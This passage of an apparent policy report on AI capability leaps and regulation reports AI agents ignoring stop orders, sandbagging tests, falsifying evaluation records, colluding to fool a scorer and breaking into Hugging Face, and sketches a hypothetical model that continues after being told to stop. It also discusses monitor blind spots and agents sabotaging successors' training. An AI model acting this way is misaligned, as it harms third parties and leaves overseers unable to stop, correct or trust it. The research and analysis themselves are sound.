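The table's figures, all for Terminal-Bench, suggest that obedience alone is a poor measure of safety. Gemini 3.1 Pro nearly always stopped when its operator told it to, but it also stopped for most of the planted messages. If a hospital used it to order supplies, a dishonest supplier might halt the ordering with one line in a price list. Claude Fable 5 ignored nearly all the planted messages but also ignored almost a quarter of the genuine orders it couldn't check. Most models ignore fewer genuine orders when they have a way to verify them, so regulators who require a stop control should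 also require a way for the system to recognise who is using it.

On the two standard sets, the models only responded to a recording and none of their commands ran, so the test can show whether a model carries on but not whether it would sabotage a switch. In the runs without signatures, 77% of the failures involved neither a refusal nor a request for delay, and the model usually continued with its task. A company that watched only for explicit refusals would have missed most of the failures.

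Even a low rate matters when a developer runs many agents. If 1% of 20,000 agents ignored an order to stop, 200 would still be running.

### Models that hide ability or disguise their actions

TC260's second claim combines two kinds of behaviour. The part about deliberately doing worse best fits an experiment Apollo Research published in December 2024, though this is an inference, because several groups have studied the subject. Apollo gave models a multiplication test along with a document about the consequences of their score. Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 99% of the questions correctly when the document gave it a reason to do well, but 34% when the document said the developers would remove some of its abilities if it scored above 50%. Claude 3 Opus and OpenAI's o1 also did worse.

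Apollo planted the motive in the document, as Anthropic did with the emails, so the rates are weak evidence of how often models do this unprompted. The tests show that a model can connect a test score with its consequences and adjust its answers.

A model that hides its ability only in tests must also be able to recognise them. In 2025, Joe Needham and colleagues asked models to tell tests from real use in 1,000 samples. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.83 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, compared with 0.92 for people. Tests built from recordings of real developers' work, as in Biyani and colleagues' study, are a sensible response, since outside judges found them significantly harder to recognise than tests from standard sets. A developer could make new tests from its own users' sessions, which a model would not have seen in training.

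Evidence that models hide their ability in real evaluations is much weaker. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) describes a pre-release review of GPT-5 in which another AI system examined the model's reasoning. METR judged that GPT-5 was unlikely to be underperforming on purpose but found many cases of cheating. AISI later searched its own records and also found much cheating but no unprompted underperformance. So far, models seem much more likely to inflate their scores than to lower them.

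An incident in July 2026 lends some support to the second part of TC260's claim, about disguised actions. OpenAI's agents tried to falsify the records of their own tests, and investigators found successful falsifications in about 7% of the records they examined. METR published this finding less than three weeks before TC260 released its framework. The committee may have drawn on it or on earlier reports of the same incident.

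### Models that copy themselves

Self-copying was one of TC260's fears in 2024 and 2025, though it is not among the three claims in the committee's evidence box. The best-known academic claim of it came from Fudan University in Shanghai in December 2024. Researchers there built agents on two models that anyone could download, Meta's Llama 3.1 70B and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 72B, and asked the agents to replicate themselves. The Llama agent produced a separate working copy in five of ten trials, and the Qwen agent did so in nine of ten. The researchers described this as crossing a red line.

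Critics object to the set-up more than to the result. The researchers told the agents to make copies of themselves and gave them software for running commands. The model's files were already on the machine where the copy ran. Under these conditions, self-replication resembles installing a program, which capable agents do every day. The agents did not have to steal guarded files from a developer, pay for another computer or keep anyone from switching the copy off. Ten trials is also a small sample, and five successes would be compatible with a true success rate of about 20% to 80%.

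The criticism is fair for a closed model such as GPT-5, whose developer guards the files. It is weaker for open models because nobody needs to steal them, so a rogue agent built on one would mainly need money and computing power. AISI's tests cover obtaining both, which makes them more informative than Fudan's. Neither set of tests shows a model copying itself without being told to.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

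The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face is the most likely source of TC260's third claim, but this is an inference, because other companies' agents had also escaped. The Decoder reports that Anthropic disclosed similar escapes by agents trying to cheat, and that METR documented dozens more incidents of misbehaviour across the major AI companies.

The fullest independent account is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI. They examined about 1,300 records of agents' work, including the reasoning the agents wrote before acting, and more than 70,000 messages and files the agents had sent one another. Because this was an incident and not an experiment, it had no control group, but it involved far more agents than most experiments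 do.

OpenAI was testing its models' hacking ability with ExploitGym, a set of tasks in which an agent has to break into a program through one specified weakness. The agent proves it succeeded by retrieving a secret piece of data, called a flag. The ExploitGym paper estimates that 30% to 40% of the programs can't be broken into through the specified weakness, which was unintended. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, some with enough computing budget to run for days. It had switched off certain safeguards to measure the models' full ability, and it intended the agents to be isolated from one another and from the internet.

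The trouble had begun two months earlier. On 12 May, according to OpenAI's technical report, an agent in a training run could not reach a file it needed, so it left a note for other agents in a shared service meant for installing software: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" Other agents found such notes and added their own. On 27 June a security tool raised an alert, and staff traced the activity to an ExploitGym run, but the on-call team advised that nobody needed to stop it. In early July, the agents' activity overloaded the service and caused an outage. OpenAI replaced the service, blocked the weaknesses it had found and resumed the tests on 7 July.

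The next evening, an agent with an impossible task found another way to leave messages and asked for help. More than 50 agents joined the exchange within a few hours, and about 1,200 eventually took part. They quickly worked out how to calculate the correct flag for any task without breaking into anything. But they had read the published paper on ExploitGym and concluded that a scorer would check their records and fail any agent that had not used the intended method. OpenAI had not set up such a check, so the agents could have submitted their flags and received full marks. Instead, they spent days looking for ways to fool the scorer they expected.

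One agent with a large budget became a coordinator and sent roughly a tenth of all assignments while it was active. Groups of agents tried to replace the target programs with easier ones, falsify their records and learn how the scoring worked. Their search for information about scoring led them to Hugging Face, which hosts data from AI tests. On 10 July, an agent found Hugging Face login details that users had accidentally exposed online. The next day, agents got into the company's systems, and hundreds left other projects to join the attack. About 700 took part.

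OpenAI reports that its agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production machines and downloaded four private collections of code and some internal data. Many agents, including the main coordinators of the attack, stopped at the same moment early on 12 July. METR does not know why but suspects that an outside process ended their runs. Hugging Face shut out the rest on 13 July.

METR found that about 95% of the agents ran on an unreleased OpenAI research model, which it calls the "highly-persistent internal model". The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already on public sale. OpenAI stresses that its public products have safeguards that these agents lacked. That is a reasonable defence of the products but not of the tests. Developers have to remove some safeguards to measure a dangerous ability, so the test environment itself needs to be secure.

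### Why the agents joined

METR had an AI system classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour. An agent could have several motives. Ninety-seven wanted access to the scorer or information about it, 89 wanted solutions or records of other agents' attempts, 66 wanted shared infrastructure or login details more generally, and only 21 mentioned helping other agents. The main motive was understanding the scorer for about 60% and finding solutions or records for about 30%. METR did not check these classifications carefully, but the conclusion that most agents wanted a better score fits the rest of its evidence.

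Conflicting instructions explain little here, though they are the strongest objection to the Palisade study. The agents had instructions to use only the specified weakness, and many wrote that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task. One gave its reasons for continuing: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." At least one refused to take part. Others limited what they did, and one vetoed a plan to email a researcher for access because it considered this manipulation. METR concludes that such concerns rarely changed what the agents did. In all the records, it found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, and none that tried to.

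Many of the tasks were impossible, which made the setting artificial in one respect, but Hugging Face's machines were real and its staff had not consented. Ordinary work also includes impossible tasks. If an agent were asked to find an invoice deleted years ago, its employer would want it to report the failure instead of searching another company's files.

Training for scores probably explains much of this behaviour. Developers train models by rewarding successful results, which can also reward cheating if the scoring has a flaw. OpenAI calls this a common problem in training and evaluation, and says persistence is valuable but can make misbehaviour worse. It also acknowledges training the agents on its research model during the months when the unauthorised messages and internet access were available. The model could therefore have learned that such methods work, but METR was not allowed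 to investigate how the behaviour arose.

The evidence that the agents wanted to survive is especially weak. Some deliberately ended or endangered their own runs so that the others could learn about the scorer, which an agent that valued its own continuation above everything else would not have done. These agents often volunteered because they had already seen a flag by improper means and believed this had ruined their chance of passing.

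Power-seeking is harder to rule out as a motive, because many agents did seek more access than they had. They seem to have sought it mostly as a means to a better score, which fits the usual theoretical argument for loss of control, even though the objective here was trivial. The motive made no difference to Hugging Face, but it matters for prevention, because removing impossible tasks and flawed scoring would reduce the motive to cheat for a better score and might do little about a motive to gain power.

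METR found 96 records in which an agent had made it look as though it ran one command while something else happened. All were small, obvious tests of the technique. The agents openly discussed fooling the automated scorer and often tried to get past automated security checks, but METR found only rare, weak signs of intent to deceive people.

### How far to trust the investigation

METR's account has serious limits, most of which METR discloses. OpenAI chose the period under investigation and could remove non-public information from the published text. METR took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of OpenAI's computing credits. The investigators could not question or test the research model because OpenAI had deactivated it. Greenblatt (2026), the Redwood member of the team, adds in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that the investigators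 could not assess OpenAI's safeguards or its plans to fix them.

The records were also too long for three people to read, so the investigators relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, to analyse them. METR found that the model often adopted the point of view of the agent whose record it was reading, and in one case failed to make clear that an agent's behaviour was malicious and deceptive. METR also cannot rule out that the model lied.

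These limits weaken some findings more than others. The message count and the break-in do not depend on anyone's interpretation of an agent's motives, and OpenAI confirms the attack in its own report. The finding that agents rarely tried to deceive people is much weaker, because it depends on a model that may be biased having found few such attempts. For the next incident, investigators should at least have a model from a different developer check the first model's interpretation.

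### Weak control and little evidence of a leap

Hugging Face shut OpenAI's agents out on 13 July and disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI did not notice suspicious activity in its own systems until 19 July, so for several days it did not know that its agents had carried out the attack. OpenAI also reports that its agents broke into parts of the company's own research systems, and METR places some of that activity between 13 and 19 July.

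This was loss of control only in the mildest sense of the term, because people could still stop the agents once they knew what was happening. Their main failure was not noticing sooner. Verma (2026) makes a similar point about the summer's escapes in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them*, arguing that the ability to detect loss of control has not kept pace with AI's capabilities.

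The incident's severity is ambiguous on the five-level scale that the Institute for Security and Technology had proposed five months earlier. The step from the third level to the fourth depends on whether people can still reverse the situation, and by that test the break-in belongs no higher than the third. But the institute also associates the fourth level with active concealment, real harm and systems that work against their safety mechanisms, and the July agents showed some of each. On the blog Planned Obsolescence, Ajeya Cotra, one of METR's two investigators, called the incident a major warning shot that "might be the last one we get".

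None of this is evidence that AI's capabilities jumped. The attack probably did not require a jump. The statistician's blog post *Brief notes on the OpenAI/Hugging Face incident* concludes that hacking Hugging Face took no more ability than GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Mythos 5 were already known to have. Agents had been leaving one another notes since May and were reaching the internet without permission by the end of that month. The behaviour then spread suddenly on 11 July, when the share of agents participating in the message board rose from about 20% to more than 90% within hours, although no model had changed.

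The shutdown tests provide even less evidence about speed, because each measures a group of models once. The gap between the 88% to 95% in Palisade's study and the low rates in Biyani and colleagues' can't show whether models have become more or less obedient, because the tasks, the instructions and the definition of resistance all differ. To detect a jump, researchers would have to give the same test to successive models at short intervals, as AISI does for hacking.

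The July incident suggests one way a leap could happen without a new model. METR believes that the agents together reached several milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have reached, even with much more time. It is cautious about this because the agents never achieved their main aim and some of the cooperation may have distracted them. But if 1,200 connected agents can do things that one cannot, connecting them raises their joint ability at once, and a regulator who tests one agent at a time would miss the change.

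## Researchers' arguments for and against sudden leaps

Nobody has yet seen a leap like the one TC260 warned about. The argument for expecting one is mostly theoretical and about sixty years old. Critics of this argument accept that AI may speed up AI research, but expect the acceleration to be gradual enough for people to anticipate it.

### The intelligence-explosion argument

The British statistician I. J. Good argued in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) that a machine that surpassed people at every intellectual activity would also surpass them at designing machines, because design is an intellectual activity. It could design a better machine, which could design a better one still, leading to an "intelligence explosion". Good thought the first such machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us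 how to keep it under control".

The argument now usually has four steps:

1. AI systems learn to do AI research as well as people.
2. Each improvement speeds up the next, so progress feeds on itself.
3. Capability grows faster than developers can test systems and correct their faults.
4. A system with the wrong aims becomes able to resist control.

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined the rate at which a machine's intelligence grows as the skilled effort that goes into improving it, divided by how hard it is to improve. Once the machine supplies most of that effort itself, the effort grows with its intelligence, and growth accelerates unless improvement gets harder just as quickly.

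Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, compared this with a nuclear chain reaction. The reaction dies out if each split atom splits slightly fewer than one other on average, and grows exponentially if it splits slightly more than one. A small change in the average decides the outcome. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), he also drew on human evolution. Human brains are only about three times the size of chimpanzees' and have a similar design, yet humans can do vastly more.

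Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and 23 co-authors (2024) made a more cautious case in *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*. They saw no fundamental reason for AI progress to stop at human level, and pointed out that AI can work faster than people and that its developers can copy it millions of times. They warned that people could irreversibly lose control of autonomous systems with undesirable goals, and called for safety rules that take effect automatically when AI reaches certain abilities.

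A system could become highly intelligent in a week and remain as docile as I. J. Good hoped, but a sudden leap makes wrong aims more dangerous because developers have less time to find them.

### Fast but continuous growth

The economist Robin Hanson, who debated Yudkowsky in 2008, argued that innovation mostly consists of many small improvements made by many organisations that copy one another. On this view, no single machine would get far ahead of the rest of the world.

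Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, argued in *Takeoff speeds* (2018) that someone would build an AI that is mediocre at improving AI before anyone built one that is excellent at it. The mediocre one would already have sped up research, so the excellent one would arrive when the world was already changing quickly and people had had some warning. He defined a "slow takeoff" as one in which world output doubles over four years before it first doubles in a single year. At 3% annual growth, doubling takes about 23 years, so even a slow takeoff would be the fastest economic change in history.

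Christiano also responded to the chimpanzee example. He argued that evolution was not selecting chimpanzees for their ability to invent technology, which left a lot of room for rapid gains once that ability began to matter. AI companies, by contrast, already work hard to make their models useful for research and have probably taken the easy gains. This seems right for steady refinement of known methods, but it is less convincing if somebody finds a new method that nobody had been trying to improve.

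The two sides disagree more about how much warning people will get than about how capable AI may become. Even if capabilities grow continuously, only people who measure that growth will get a warning.

### How strong the feedback has to be

A simple equation shows what the dispute depends on:

dA/dt = kA^p

Here *A* is AI's ability to do AI research, *t* is time in years and *k* sets the initial speed. The exponent *p* describes how strongly ability feeds back into progress. If *p* is 0, better AI doesn't speed up research, and ability rises by the same amount every year. If *p* is 1, growth is exponential, with a constant doubling time. If *p* is above 1, each doubling takes less time than the one before, and if it is below 1, each takes longer.

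The solution for *p* = 1 is *A* = e^(kt), when *A* starts at 1. For other values it is *A* = [1 + (1 − p)kt]^(1/(1 − p)). With *k* at 1 a year, the results are:

| | p = 0.5 | p = 1 | p = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ability after 3 months | 1.27 | 1.28 | 1.33 |
| Ability after 6 months | 1.6 | 1.6 | 2.0 |
| Ability after 0.9 years | 2.1 | 2.5 | 10 |
| Time needed for the first doubling | 9.9 months | 8.3 months | 6 months |
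| Time needed for the second doubling | 14.1 months | 8.3 months | 3 months |

With *p* at 2, ability reaches 100 about five weeks after it reaches 10, and becomes infinite after exactly one year. Infinite ability is impossible, so something outside the equation, such as the supply of chips, would have to slow the growth first. Even this curve has no break, though a rise that looks smooth in daily measurements would look like an explosion in yearly ones.

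The three-month figures are the hardest for governments to use because they differ by only about 5%, and no existing test of AI research ability is that precise. An official who waited until the data clearly distinguished an explosive curve from an ordinary one would lose much of the time available to respond.

In the earlier example of recursive self-improvement, each doubling took three quarters as long as the one before, which corresponds to a *p* of about 1.4. Nobody knows the real value. METR's *Notes* include a July 2026 summary of a paper that models whether the feedback could be strong enough to sustain itself. The value of *p* can also change, because better AI hardly speeds up research while people still do nearly all of it.

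### Chips, experiments and harder ideas

The main limit on *p* may be computing power. A company with chips for ten large experiments can run only ten, no matter how many AI researchers propose experiments. If AI researchers multiply faster than chips, each new researcher contributes less.

Experiments also take time. If testing a new training method in a large model takes three months, a cleverer researcher may choose a better method to test but can't learn the result in a week. Mathematics avoids this delay because a computer can check each step of a proof almost at once. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha et al., 2026), a paper from Apollo Research, reports that OpenAI resolved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, by running about 10,000 coordinated agents for 88 hours.

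Ideas may also become harder to find. Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones and colleagues (2020) calculated that doubling the density of computer chips took more than 18 times as many researchers as it had in the early 1970s. This is good evidence that *p* can fall as a field matures. But chips kept improving because the industry hired more researchers, and AI could add researchers much faster than universities can.

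Pistillo and colleagues conclude instead that such bottlenecks could cause gradual automation to produce a sudden acceleration near its end. Research can go only as fast as its slowest stage, so each further step of automation speeds up the whole more than the last. If AI did half the work instantly and people did the rest at their old pace, research would go twice as fast. At 90% automation it would go ten times as fast, and at 99% a hundred times as fast.

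The same arithmetic supports the sceptics. If waiting for experiments makes up 20% of a project and nobody can shorten that wait, the project can never go more than five times as fast. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* adds that some bottlenecks appear only when earlier ones disappear. For example, few people foresaw how much energy infrastructure data centres would need until companies had begun spending hundreds of billions of dollars on them.

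AI's own research skill is another bottleneck. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, October 2026) describes an experiment by the research group Epoch AI in which AI agents had to invent a training technique as good as one from a recent human paper they had never seen. Their best efforts achieved 15% of the human technique's improvement, although the experiments used thousands of dollars' worth of computing time. The result covers only one technique, and inventing a new method is unusually hard. But unlike a count of the code AI has written, the experiment tests a skill the intelligence-explosion argument depends on.

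### Emergent abilities and the ten-step task

Particular abilities can appear suddenly even if research speeds up gradually. Jason Wei and co-authors (2022) called an ability "emergent" if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller ones. In one of their examples, small versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 scored close to zero on simple arithmetic, but a version with 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) scored much higher.

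Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo (2023) replied that many of these jumps came from how the tests were scored. If only exact answers count, a model that answers 1,235 when the correct sum is 1,234 gets no marks, the same as a model whose answer is nowhere close. When they gave partial credit for nearly correct answers, the sudden rise became a smooth one. They also found that over 92% of the claimed emergent abilities in a large collection of tests appeared under just two scoring methods, both all-or-nothing or close to it.

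This is a strong objection to the idea that something inside a model changes abruptly, but a much weaker reason for regulators to worry less, because real-world tasks are often all-or-nothing too. If shutting down a water company's pumps takes ten steps, a hacker who completes only nine fails.

The success rates of a task's steps multiply, as they do across the four stages of self-replication. If a task needs ten correct steps in a row and a model gets each step right 80% of the time, it completes the task 11% of the time (0.8¹⁰). At 95% a step, it succeeds 60% of the time. A moderate and possibly smooth improvement at each step can therefore take a model from usually failing the whole task to usually completing it.

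More frequent tests would make the rise look less abrupt. With 85% and 90% accuracy per step, the model would complete the task 20% and 35% of the time, so an official who saw all four results would have some warning. Measuring the accuracy of single steps would help even more, because it rises before complete successes become common.

The success rate can also rise without any change in the model. If an agent that gets each step right 80% of the time notices every mistake and retries that step once, with the same chance of success, its accuracy per step rises to 96%, and it completes the ten-step task 66% of the time. A company could achieve much of this gain by adding a program that checks the agent's work.

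Real tests show a similar pattern. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported "continued improvement" on single hacking challenges but "significant improvement" on multi-step simulated attacks. Performance on long tasks can improve faster than on short ones. In a 32-step attack with no retries, for example, raising the accuracy of each step from 80% to 95% would lift the success rate from under 0.1% to 19%.

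A smooth measure of progress is also of limited use if nobody knows which abilities will appear at which level. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes Yudkowsky's complaint that nobody had predicted this for OpenAI's smoothest measure.

### Training loss has fallen faster

That measure is pretraining loss. In pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns to predict what comes next in vast amounts of text. The loss measures how badly the model predicts text it has not seen, so lower is better. Unlike many tests, the loss has no pass mark and no maximum that models reach, because it measures prediction itself and gives partial credit.

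In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published loss figures for 13 of the company's models since GPT-3.5, measured on the same sample of OpenAI's code. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to the data. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. Standard scaling laws would suggest a slowdown. The estimate depends on how METR fits the trend, and METR's range is four to ten times, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

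If a leap means progress much faster than the earlier trend, this is the clearest example in the 2026 data, but that doesn't show that AI caused it. In *gw's Shortform*, a pseudonymous comment on LessWrong, gw (2026) offers a more ordinary explanation. gw suggests that OpenAI had failed to scale up its pretraining for two years, then solved the problem in early 2026, applied two years of accumulated human research at once and used computing power it previously couldn't exploit. gw doesn't claim to be certain but thinks other explanations have to be more convincing than this one.

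The earlier data fit gw's account well. Mowshowitz notes that the loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, and that most of OpenAI's progress in between came from later stages of training. A company catching up after a long delay would produce a bend like this in the curve. Mowshowitz also reports the philosopher Toby Ord's concern that the curve's shape may be a measurement artefact, and notes that OpenAI admits its test sample is small, but he doubts that this explains the result.

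gw's explanation is less comforting than it looks. If two years of research can pile up behind one obstacle and take effect together when somebody removes it, a leap needs no recursive self-improvement. An official who had relied on the trend from 2022 to 2025 would have been just as surprised.

Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's loss curve on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Techkoll reports that, according to METR, this loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, though less clearly than OpenAI's. This may be partly because Anthropic's loss was already falling before 2026, while OpenAI's was fairly flat. The two companies use different data, so their figures are not directly comparable.

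Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, calls loss an excellent research tool but points out that it doesn't reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to solve problems through rewards. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, compares OpenAI's GPT-4o with its later reasoning model o3. The two had roughly the same loss, but GPT-4o scored 127 on a scale of general capability and o3 scored 149. Tracking only loss would have missed this large gain.

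### The capability indices have not jumped with it

The Epoch Capabilities Index, on which o3 scored 149, combines many tests into one number. Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the best score had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. In November, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174, five points above the previous best, or about four months of progress at the earlier pace.

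Techkoll reports that METR sees no break in this index, or in METR's own, that matches the break in OpenAI's loss. METR suggests this may be because models also differ in how well they use extra output, such as long written reasoning, and OpenAI's models have relied on this to different degrees over time. A model with a much better loss might then gain less from reasoning than its predecessors did. This is still a hypothesis, and METR published it as a research note, which gets less review than its reports.

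Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* finds that the index did speed up earlier, around the arrival of reasoning models, when companies also began to use more reinforcement learning and more computing power to run their models. One measure, a set of unusual programming problems that gives models only five attempts and no outside tools, showed no acceleration. Epoch AI suggests that companies had not been training models for such conditions. If so, the leap was real but uneven, and a government that chose the wrong test could miss it.

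A recent comment on *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a long-running LessWrong page, breaks the index down by company. OpenAI's rate of progress roughly doubled in 2024 and Anthropic's in late 2025, with steady growth before and after. Many people attribute Anthropic's acceleration to AI agents that help with its research, but nobody explained OpenAI's that way, because the agents of 2024 were not good enough. The pseudonymous nostalgebraist therefore suspects that Anthropic simply adopted large-scale reasoning training later than OpenAI did.

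One of the best arguments against reading the recent data as the start of an explosion is that progress doubled in speed once and then followed a straight line. With *p* above 1, progress should keep accelerating, so this pattern looks more like the effect of one new method. But a straight line through a few noisy points is weak evidence, and the table for *dA/dt* shows how similar the curves for different values of *p* look at first.

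An index also shows an acceleration only after a delay. METR (2026) calls capability trends a lagging metric, because they show the effect of AI-led research only once a finished model has the new abilities. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, warn that abilities relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure. A steady index is therefore better evidence about the past year than about what is happening inside companies now.

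### Claude Mythos Preview

When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, it described the model as a leap in finding and exploiting software weaknesses. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) examined the two abilities separately and found good evidence of a leap in only one.

Epoch AI combined about fifteen hacking tests into an index of models' ability to exploit weaknesses. On this index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5 months. Some earlier comparisons had found little difference between the two models, but they used an early version of Mythos Preview or tests on which both models scored close to the maximum.

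The evidence about finding software flaws is harder to interpret. Across 21 organisations, the number of serious flaws found was 142% above the 2025 average in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in credits for the search, so companies may have found more flaws because they looked harder. In curl, a widely used and heavily checked piece of software, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that it was better than earlier tools.

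A seven-month lead is large, but it is not an explosion. A regulator with yearly reviews would hardly have distinguished it from an ordinary year's progress, though a bank that had planned to replace vulnerable software over the next seven months would have noticed immediately. Epoch AI thinks that wide access to such models would force companies to repair flaws much faster, regardless of the underlying trend.

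### How much AI research AI already does

The first step of the intelligence-explosion argument is already partly true. Toner, Beers and colleagues (2026) report in *When AI Builds AI*, an account of an expert workshop, that by January 2026 AI systems had become "increasingly integral parts of the research pipeline" at leading companies. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says that recursive self-improvement is not inevitable but could come sooner than most institutions are ready for.

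Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes ways to track how fast AI development is moving, including the share of research that AI performs. Campbell (2026) reported in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* that Anthropic's model Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. "Leads" means that Claude does most of a task from a general request while people supervise and correct it. Claude did none of the measured work fully autonomously.

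The method is more detailed than those behind most company claims. According to *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology site IT之家, Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its July records and internal messages and sorted them into 542 categories. But Claude investigated how each task was done, and another copy of Claude rated how automated it was. A model that overestimated its own contribution could inflate the result, so outside researchers should rate a sample by hand.

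Even an accurate figure for the share of research work that AI leads would not measure how much AI speeds up research. If AI did 26% of the work instantly and the rest took as long as before, research would go only about 1.35 times as fast. The true effect could be larger because AI also helps with most of the remaining work, or smaller because people still supervise the tasks it leads.

Counts of code have the same problem. *When AI builds itself* reports that Anthropic's engineers were delivering eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025. In a July 2026 note, METR's Thomas Kwa calculated that such a rise could mean individual researchers had become a little over twice as productive. Code had become easier to produce, so people used more of it.

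Hobbhahn (2026) reports in *On Testifying on Misaligned AI in the U.S. Senate* that when Anthropic asked Claude to speed up the training code for a small model, it achieved a threefold speed-up in May 2025 and a 52-fold one in April 2026. This task has a clear score that an agent can check after every attempt. Claude's success is compatible with the poor results in Owen and Bye's test, where agents had to find a promising idea first.

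Pistillo and colleagues cite a METR report that Anthropic's models were improving at about twice their earlier rate on well-specified tasks, probably with help from internal AI. But nostalgebraist attributes the doubling to later training in reasoning, which would not require that help. To distinguish between these explanations, METR would have to know how much of the gain came from new computing power and human ideas, but most of the decisive evidence was redacted from the public version of its report.

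By contrast, Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that it saw no significant speed-up in its own progress, although AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). Its internal capability index had risen steadily, and about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more computing power and organisational investment.

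Then, in an interview published on 29 November, the lab's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its recent gains, The News International reported. He may have meant only that AI helps to build new models, which would not contradict the October report. The situation may also have changed in a few weeks. For now the October report deserves more weight, because it gave measurements and explained an apparent exception, while the interview gave a general impression.

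### Handing research over to AI

In a paper that Apollo Research published on 23 November 2026, Pistillo and colleagues argue that AI research could lead to loss of control without an intelligence explosion, because companies are gradually handing that research over to AI agents. They call this process "Handoff" and divide it into carrying out the work, reviewing it and making decisions.

AI agents wrote more than 90% of the code added to Anthropic's codebase, and OpenAI's research organisation used 5.7 workdays of agent effort for each human workday. AI now also does most of the review. Anthropic's monitoring system flags roughly 100,000 records of agent activity a week, and people examine about 50 of them. People still make the most important decisions, but Pistillo and colleagues expect that agents will soon choose research questions and perhaps approve the use of new models.

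Pistillo and colleagues most fear a "misalignment cycle", in which an agent with the wrong aims might alter the next model's training data or sabotage its tests so that the new model shared those aims and was more capable. Each step could be small, but after several generations people would face a far more capable system whose faults nobody had found. Recursive self-improvement would speed up this cycle, and they cite forecasts that several years of progress could fit into one.

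They do not show that such a cycle has begun. The paper relies heavily on the companies' own statements, including the forecast that people will be fully out of the process in 2027 or 2028, and companies that want investment have reason to be optimistic about automation. The low share of human review may also be less worrying than it sounds, because most agent activity is routine, like the card payments a bank processes without an employee inspecting each one.

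The lack of evidence on whether dangerous actions get through is more worrying than the low percentage. Pistillo and colleagues report that Apollo Research has tested how much the AI monitors miss, but no company has published a comparable test of the people who back them up. They propose hiding deliberate flaws in the agents' work and counting how many get past both the monitors and the people. American airport security already runs a similar test by projecting images of weapons onto the screens of staff who check luggage.

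How quickly people respond also matters. In one incident at OpenAI, a monitor flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but the run continued for another two and a half hours. If an incident produced 5,000 flags that each needed human review, clearing them at Anthropic's usual rate of 50 a week would take almost two years. A company would hurry in an emergency, as Pistillo and colleagues acknowledge, but it could not train thousands of competent reviewers overnight. If agents suddenly became ten times as productive, the people checking them would have ten times as much work before anyone had finished testing the new model.

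## How the frameworks compare with each other and with the researchers' arguments

Nobody has yet had to apply these rules to a real capability leap, so the easiest way to compare them is to apply them to a hypothetical one.

### One invented case under four sets of rules

Suppose a developer with annual revenue of $2 billion has trained a model with 3 × 10²⁶ operations and uses it only inside the company. The last full evaluation was on 1 March 2027, and the next is due on 1 September. In May, the company trains the model further and gives it new tools. The model can now, without help, choose a research question, run the experiments and improve the code that trains its successor, but nobody at the company has checked for this. On 20 May, an engineer notices that the computing bill has tripled and orders the model to stop. It continues for three hours, until a colleague cancels its passwords.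 Nobody is hurt, no copy leaves the company's computers, and the model never lies about what it is doing.

This is close to recursive self-improvement, but *How to govern self-improving AI* (Ginns, Preston and Murray, 2026) reserves that term for a process without human involvement. Here, people still decide which changes go into the next model.

The table covers a hypothetical company that has signed the EU's Code and does business in California and New York, and an identical company in Beijing that is subject to the Chinese rules. New York's law takes effect in January 2027. The other rules are as of December 2026.

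| | China | European Union | California | New York |
|---|---|---|---|---|
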